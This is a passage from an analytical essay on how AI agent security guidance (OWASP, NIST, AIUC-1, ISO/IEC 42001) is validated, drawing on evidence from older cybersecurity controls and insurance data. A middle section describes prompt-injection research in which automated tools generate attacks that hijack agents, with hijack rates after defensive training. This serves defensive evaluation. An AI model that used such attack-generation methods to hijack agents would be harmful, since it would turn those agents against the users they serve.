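Like much of the advice in AI security checklists, letting the invoice agent give up on an invoice is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents harm. The table lists ways publishers can support their advice, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of validation | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert vote or review | Informed people think the advice makes sense | Whether they are right |
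| Public comment | Outsiders had a chance to object | Whether anyone who knew of a problem took part |
| Cross-references between frameworks | The frameworks cover similar ground | Whether their writers reached the same view separately |
| Test of a control | The control resisted the attacks in the test | Whether it resists other attacks |
| Certification | An organisation met a standard when the auditor looked | Whether meeting the standard prevents incidents |
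| Comparison of outcomes | Firms with the control had fewer incidents | Whether the control was the reason |

The order is only rough, because a certificate based on paperwork can be weaker evidence than a good test.

### How OWASP wrote its list for agents

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies contributed to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos names a core team of nine and a review board of eleven, with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. OWASP also consulted organisations such as Airbus and JPMorgan, most of which have their own systems to defend.

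Expert reviewers can catch technical mistakes, missing attacks and fixes that no developer could carry out. In 2025 there were few other ways to validate guidance, because companies had only begun to use AI agents and had few incidents to study. But experts who read the same research and attend the same conferences can share a mistake, and adding more reviewers won't necessarily expose it.

OWASP's announcement of the list includes 19 endorsements, at least eight of them from people on the core team or the review board. One of them, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, calls the list "a thoroughly validated foundation". He bases this on technical analysis and broad collaboration, not on a measurement of whether the advice works. OWASP has since compared its other list, for LLM applications, with incident records, but that tested the ranking of the risks and not the recommended controls.

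### The sponsors' interest

Security vendors help fund OWASP's work. In September 2026, OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. In the same announcement, OWASP promoted an expanded directory of AI security products, so it both identifies the risks and helps buyers find products meant to address them.

A security company benefits if buyers think a risk is serious, and more so if the list describes the risk in terms that match the company's product. Some companies use their endorsements as advertising. In the announcement of the agentic list, HUMAN recommended its own AgenticTrust product, and Lasso mentioned its "runtime-intent security solutions".

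None of this shows that a sponsor changed an entry. OWASP needs contributors who understand agents, and many of them work for companies that sell AI or security. Some of its best advice also gives vendors nothing to sell. Mara's employer, for example, can remove a tool or make a mailbox read-only for free. Vendors have more to gain from the "intent firewalls" on Sotiropoulos's slide. Readers would benefit if each entry listed its authors' employers and disclosed whether those employers sell a remedy for that risk.

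### Public comment on NIST's overlays

NIST has been drafting its AI control overlays more openly. It released a concept paper for comment in August 2025 and opened a Slack channel where it invited people to discuss the work with its investigators. It planned to write one use case at a time and to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

By January 2026, NIST had an annotated outline of two documents, an overview and an overlay for predictive AI. It took comments at a workshop, on Slack and by email, and gave people about five weeks to respond before it wrote the first full draft. By then it had pushed the first drafts back to later in the fiscal year. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), then listed a taxonomy of attacks but no finished overlay.

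Public comment improves on a review board because the drafters don't choose who objects. A hospital could warn NIST that a proposed approval step would delay treatment, which a board of security specialists might not think of. But commenting takes time, and the one developer at Mara's employer is unlikely to spend it in a NIST Slack channel. Small companies may stay silent even when they can't follow the advice. Even a well-informed commenter can usually say only whether a control is clear and practical, not how many attacks it would stop.

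NIST also tells organisations to use "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. That flexibility is reasonable, but it will make the overlays hard to evaluate, because two companies could both say they use the same overlay and have no controls in common.

### Why agreement between frameworks proves little

The groups that write security frameworks often don't work separately, so a company that sees the same control in several frameworks may be wrong to conclude that each group independently found it necessary. Sotiropoulos co-leads OWASP's work on agents and also wrote the implementation guide for the British code, and the guide's examples refer to the other standards throughout. A NIST specialist sits on OWASP's review board. NIST is building its overlays on its own earlier catalogue and its guidance for AI developers.

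The links between frameworks can also be circular. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, maps its controls to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list. The audit firm Sensiba says MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, and OWASP plans to map its agentic list to it. Counting all of these as separate endorsements of a control would count some of the same opinions more than once.

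Agreement between frameworks is stronger evidence that a control works if they chose it independently. As a hypothetical example, suppose each framework recommends 80% of the controls that work and 40% of those that don't. A recommendation then doubles the odds that a control works, because 80 ÷ 40 = 2. If the odds start even, three independent recommendations raise them to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If two of the three frameworks copied the third, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

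Frameworks can also overstate how much evidence from attacks supports other frameworks. In its 2025 review, CoSAI says that OWASP's LLM list "distills thousands of vulnerability reports", although OWASP ranked the risks by practitioners' judgment alone until 2026. CoSAI also describes more than 80 ATLAS techniques as "observed in production environments", but ATLAS includes techniques that have worked only in research.

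Cross-references are still useful for finding gaps to investigate, such as a risk that OWASP describes but that has no corresponding entry in a company's control catalogue.

### Tests that repeat the same attack

Unlike opinions and cross-references, tests provide evidence about the control itself. But the results depend on which attacks are used, as the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences showed. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) say in *PIArena* that researchers lack a common platform for comparing defences against prompt injection.

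*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which an agent trained on more attacks became easier to hijack. Two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each trained on 560 tasks, generated the attacks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33%, so PISmith looked like the better tester.

The researchers then trained agents on each tool's successful attacks in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In supervised training, it learns to copy what the original agent did when there was no attack. The table shows how many of 40 tasks attackers hijacked after this training, using the most successful of three new attacks. The last column is for attacks from the researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for finding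 new techniques.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | The researchers' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four rows, but in two of those three, the Llama rows, the gap was only one or two tasks. Zorz and others who repeat the result should mention this. The collections in the Llama rows were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so the claim that more attacks can make an agent weaker depends mostly on the first row.

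The evidence that variety matters is better. The researchers' own tool collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and produced the strongest agent in every row. A large collection evidently does no harm if the attacks differ enough.

To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack had misled the agent, then reduced these explanations to a set of basic techniques. A language model also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques explained attacks from a separate published collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while the researchers' tool reached about 0.6. This fits the idea that the older tools kept rewording a few tricks. However, the researchers haven't checked the scores against human judgment, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

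Training also made some agents much worse at ordinary tasks. The original Llama agent completed 40% of them, but only 15 to 16% after supervised training on the older tools' attacks. Filters can also reduce task completion. In the same study, a filter called PromptGuard cut the average success rate of ready-made attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33% to 10%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks the agent completed during attacks from 44% to 26%. A test that counts only blocked attacks would miss these losses and give a perfect score to an agent that refused every task.

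Checklists seldom include detailed requirements for testing. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, requires security assessments such as red-teaming before a new model or significantly changed infrastructure goes into use, and at least once a year after that. The organisation being assessed then takes whatever measures it considers necessary. An auditor can easily confirm that a test took place, but to judge its quality would also need to know how many different techniques the testers tried, how often they could retry, and how much ordinary work the AI agent could still do.

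### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Certification adds an outside auditor, but certificates differ in what the auditor examines. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 for AI agents in 2025. Schellman, an audit firm that works with both, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as focused on risk management and AIUC-1 as its technical complement.

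| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors inspect | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records | Policies and operational controls and, according to Sensiba, production code, configuration and logs |
| How often | Normally a three-year certificate with yearly checks | A yearly audit, with technical tests every quarter |
| Whether testers attack the system | Not a required part of the audit | Yes, before certification and in the quarterly tests |

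A company can include red-teaming in its ISO/IEC 42001 programme, and the auditor would then review the records. But it could also earn the certificate through careful paperwork, even if anyone could mislead its agent. AIUC-1 is better evidence about a particular agent because it includes testing that agent with attacks.

Sensiba says an agent faces "thousands of adversarial prompts" before it gets an AIUC-1 certificate, but Sensiba sells these audits, so it has a reason to describe them favourably. Buyers should also ask how many techniques those prompts cover.

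AIUC wrote the standard. According to the auditor Schellman, it also helps a company fix its gaps and then runs the attack tests, after which an independent auditor reviews the evidence. BSI, another auditor, describes its role as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC also works in insurance. It has a strong reason to test well if it has to pay when a certified agent fails, but a reason to let customers pass if it mainly earns money by selling certificates and arranging policies.

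Both standards have trouble keeping up with agents that change. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says that AIUC reviews the standard every quarter and added controls for voice agents in January 2026, so a buyer needs to know which version a certificate refers to. The agent can change more often than that. If Mara's employer connected a new payment tool the day after a test, up to three months could pass before anyone tested the agent with that tool against attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines address this by telling auditors to verify that significant changes trigger a new assessment.

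No public evidence shows that companies with either certificate have fewer AI incidents. The company behind Nx lost its publishing token despite having a SOC 2 certificate, but one case can't show whether certification helps on average.

### What insurance claims show about Cyber Essentials

Older areas of security have some evidence about outcomes. The best-known British figure concerns Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic measures such as installing updates and controlling access. Certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

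The certificate may not be the cause of the difference in insurance claims, because certified and uncertified organisations probably differ in other ways. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held the certificate, or less than 1%. Those that get one may already take security more seriously. The free insurance could also distort the comparison. A certified firm may forget that it has a policy and never claim on it, while an uncertified firm with insurance has usually chosen to buy it, perhaps because it expects to need it.

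In an earlier study, Such and others assessed Cyber Essentials using four hypothetical company networks. Of 200 real vulnerabilities drawn at random, 137 would affect at least one network, and the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, explain why this doesn't mean that the controls stop 98.5% of attacks. The study assumed that companies install updates promptly, and it chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them and only ever use about 5% of vulnerabilities.

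The data an evaluation starts from affects which controls look important. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) starts from a dataset of attacks, and patching is less prominent in its results than in earlier evaluations, which started from published flaws. That makes sense, since an update fixes most of those flaws but doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. OWASP's count of incidents is also biased towards published flaws, because most of its records came from vulnerability databases.

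The Community Defense Model, from the Center for Internet Security, is also theoretical. It maps the measures in the CIS Controls, a widely used American checklist, to the ATT&CK techniques used in common types of attack, then counts how many of those techniques the measures should counter. This is more systematic than a vote, and a similar model based on ATLAS would be useful for AI. But somebody still has to judge whether each measure counters each technique, and the count is valid only if companies carry out the measures properly. The model doesn't compare companies that use the controls with companies that don't. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) criticized the controls for being heavily marketed without any scientific scrutiny.

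### Woods and Seymour's review of 18 studies

Woods and Seymour looked for studies that connect security measures to harm at real organisations and found 18, 11 of them from industry. Reducing the attack surface, for example by closing unused network ports, was consistently the most effective measure, and installing updates quickly came second. In one insurance study, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

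Woods and Seymour's results on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, are harder to explain. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the smallest effect on claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. An attacker can also get in by another route, such as an unpatched server. AI controls may well show the same pattern. A filter that protects one agent in a test may do much less for a company that has forgotten to add it to three others.

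Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. They therefore doubt that laws requiring specific controls will reduce risk much. This is a reason to replace AI checklist questions such as "Do you apply least privilege?" with ones such as "How many of your agents can send data outside the company?"

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, so the groups they compare may differ in unmeasured ways. One study found that firms with multi-factor authentication paid 69% of ransom demands, while firms without it paid 81%. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help firms restore deleted files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in general. These differences can also make effective controls look useless. For example, banks invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them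 more.

A company's size can also hide the effect of its security. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3 percentage points more. A fair comparison of AI controls would similarly need to account for how many agents each company runs and how much outside text those agents read.

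Woods and Seymour also warn that researchers tend to study whatever they can measure from outside, such as open ports. This problem will probably be worse for AI, because an agent's permissions can't be seen from outside. Many of the industry studies omit details of their methods, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a result that makes its product look bad. But the measures that did best are mostly unglamorous and hard for vendors to sell, which makes Woods and Seymour more confident in the ranking.

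Local governments and small companies have to choose security controls before the evidence is complete. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, collected the systematic studies it could find when it designed security assessments for the state's local governments. The centre considered the CIS Controls well prioritised but didn't think it could adopt them, or any other standard, in full.

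### Whether insurers have comparable AI data

Insurers have not published comparable evidence on AI controls, though they would be a natural source of it. In the most detailed public account, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They recorded what insurers said publicly about their cover, not which claims they had paid. They counted a risk as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat their coverage figures as an upper limit.

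Some insurers may hold useful data privately. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, but performance can decline without an attacker, so the claims it receives would reveal little about prompt injection.

Insurance claims for attacks on AI agents will be hard to find. If a thief used an employee's AI assistant to steal invoices, the employer might claim under a cyber policy or a crime policy, and the insurer might not record that AI was involved. Leung and colleagues note that it is unclear whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy. Some insurers are excluding AI losses, which gives them little chance to learn from those losses. Insurers could make future comparisons possible by asking every claimant whether an agent was involved and what it had permission to do.

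### How many companies a trial would need

A randomised trial would avoid the selection problem, because chance would decide which companies get the control. Suppose 5% of companies have an AI incident each year and a control halves that to 2.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they accept a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. The number of companies needed in each group is then:

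(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the control prevented half of incidents, researchers would have to follow about 1,800 companies for a year, half of them in each group. They would expect only about 45 incidents in the group without the control and 22 or 23 in the group with it. If the control prevented a fifth of incidents, they would need about 6,700 companies in each group.

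Incidents serious enough for an insurance claim may occur at a rate far below 5%. Woods and Seymour cite an insurer whose customers had a claims frequency of 0.12%. If that were the rate during the trial, researchers would need about 39,000 companies in each group to detect the effect of a control that halved it.

Even 900 might be too few in practice, because the formula assumes that incidents at different companies are independent. Many companies use the same few models, so one flaw could affect hundreds of them at once. Also, if the control includes better logging, the companies that use it will notice more attacks, and the control could appear to cause them.

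A vendor could run such a trial more easily than a university. The maker of an email assistant might have tens of thousands of business customers and could turn on a new approval step for a random half of them. The vendor wouldn't have to leave anyone unprotected, because it could compare two designs that both seem reasonable.

Researchers can also use smaller groups if they measure something more common than incidents, such as how often people refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic needed only 1,053 testers to find that most of them did not refuse. But an effect on one measure may not carry over to another. Multi-factor authentication prevented nearly all account takeovers in one study but had only a modest effect on insurance claims in another.
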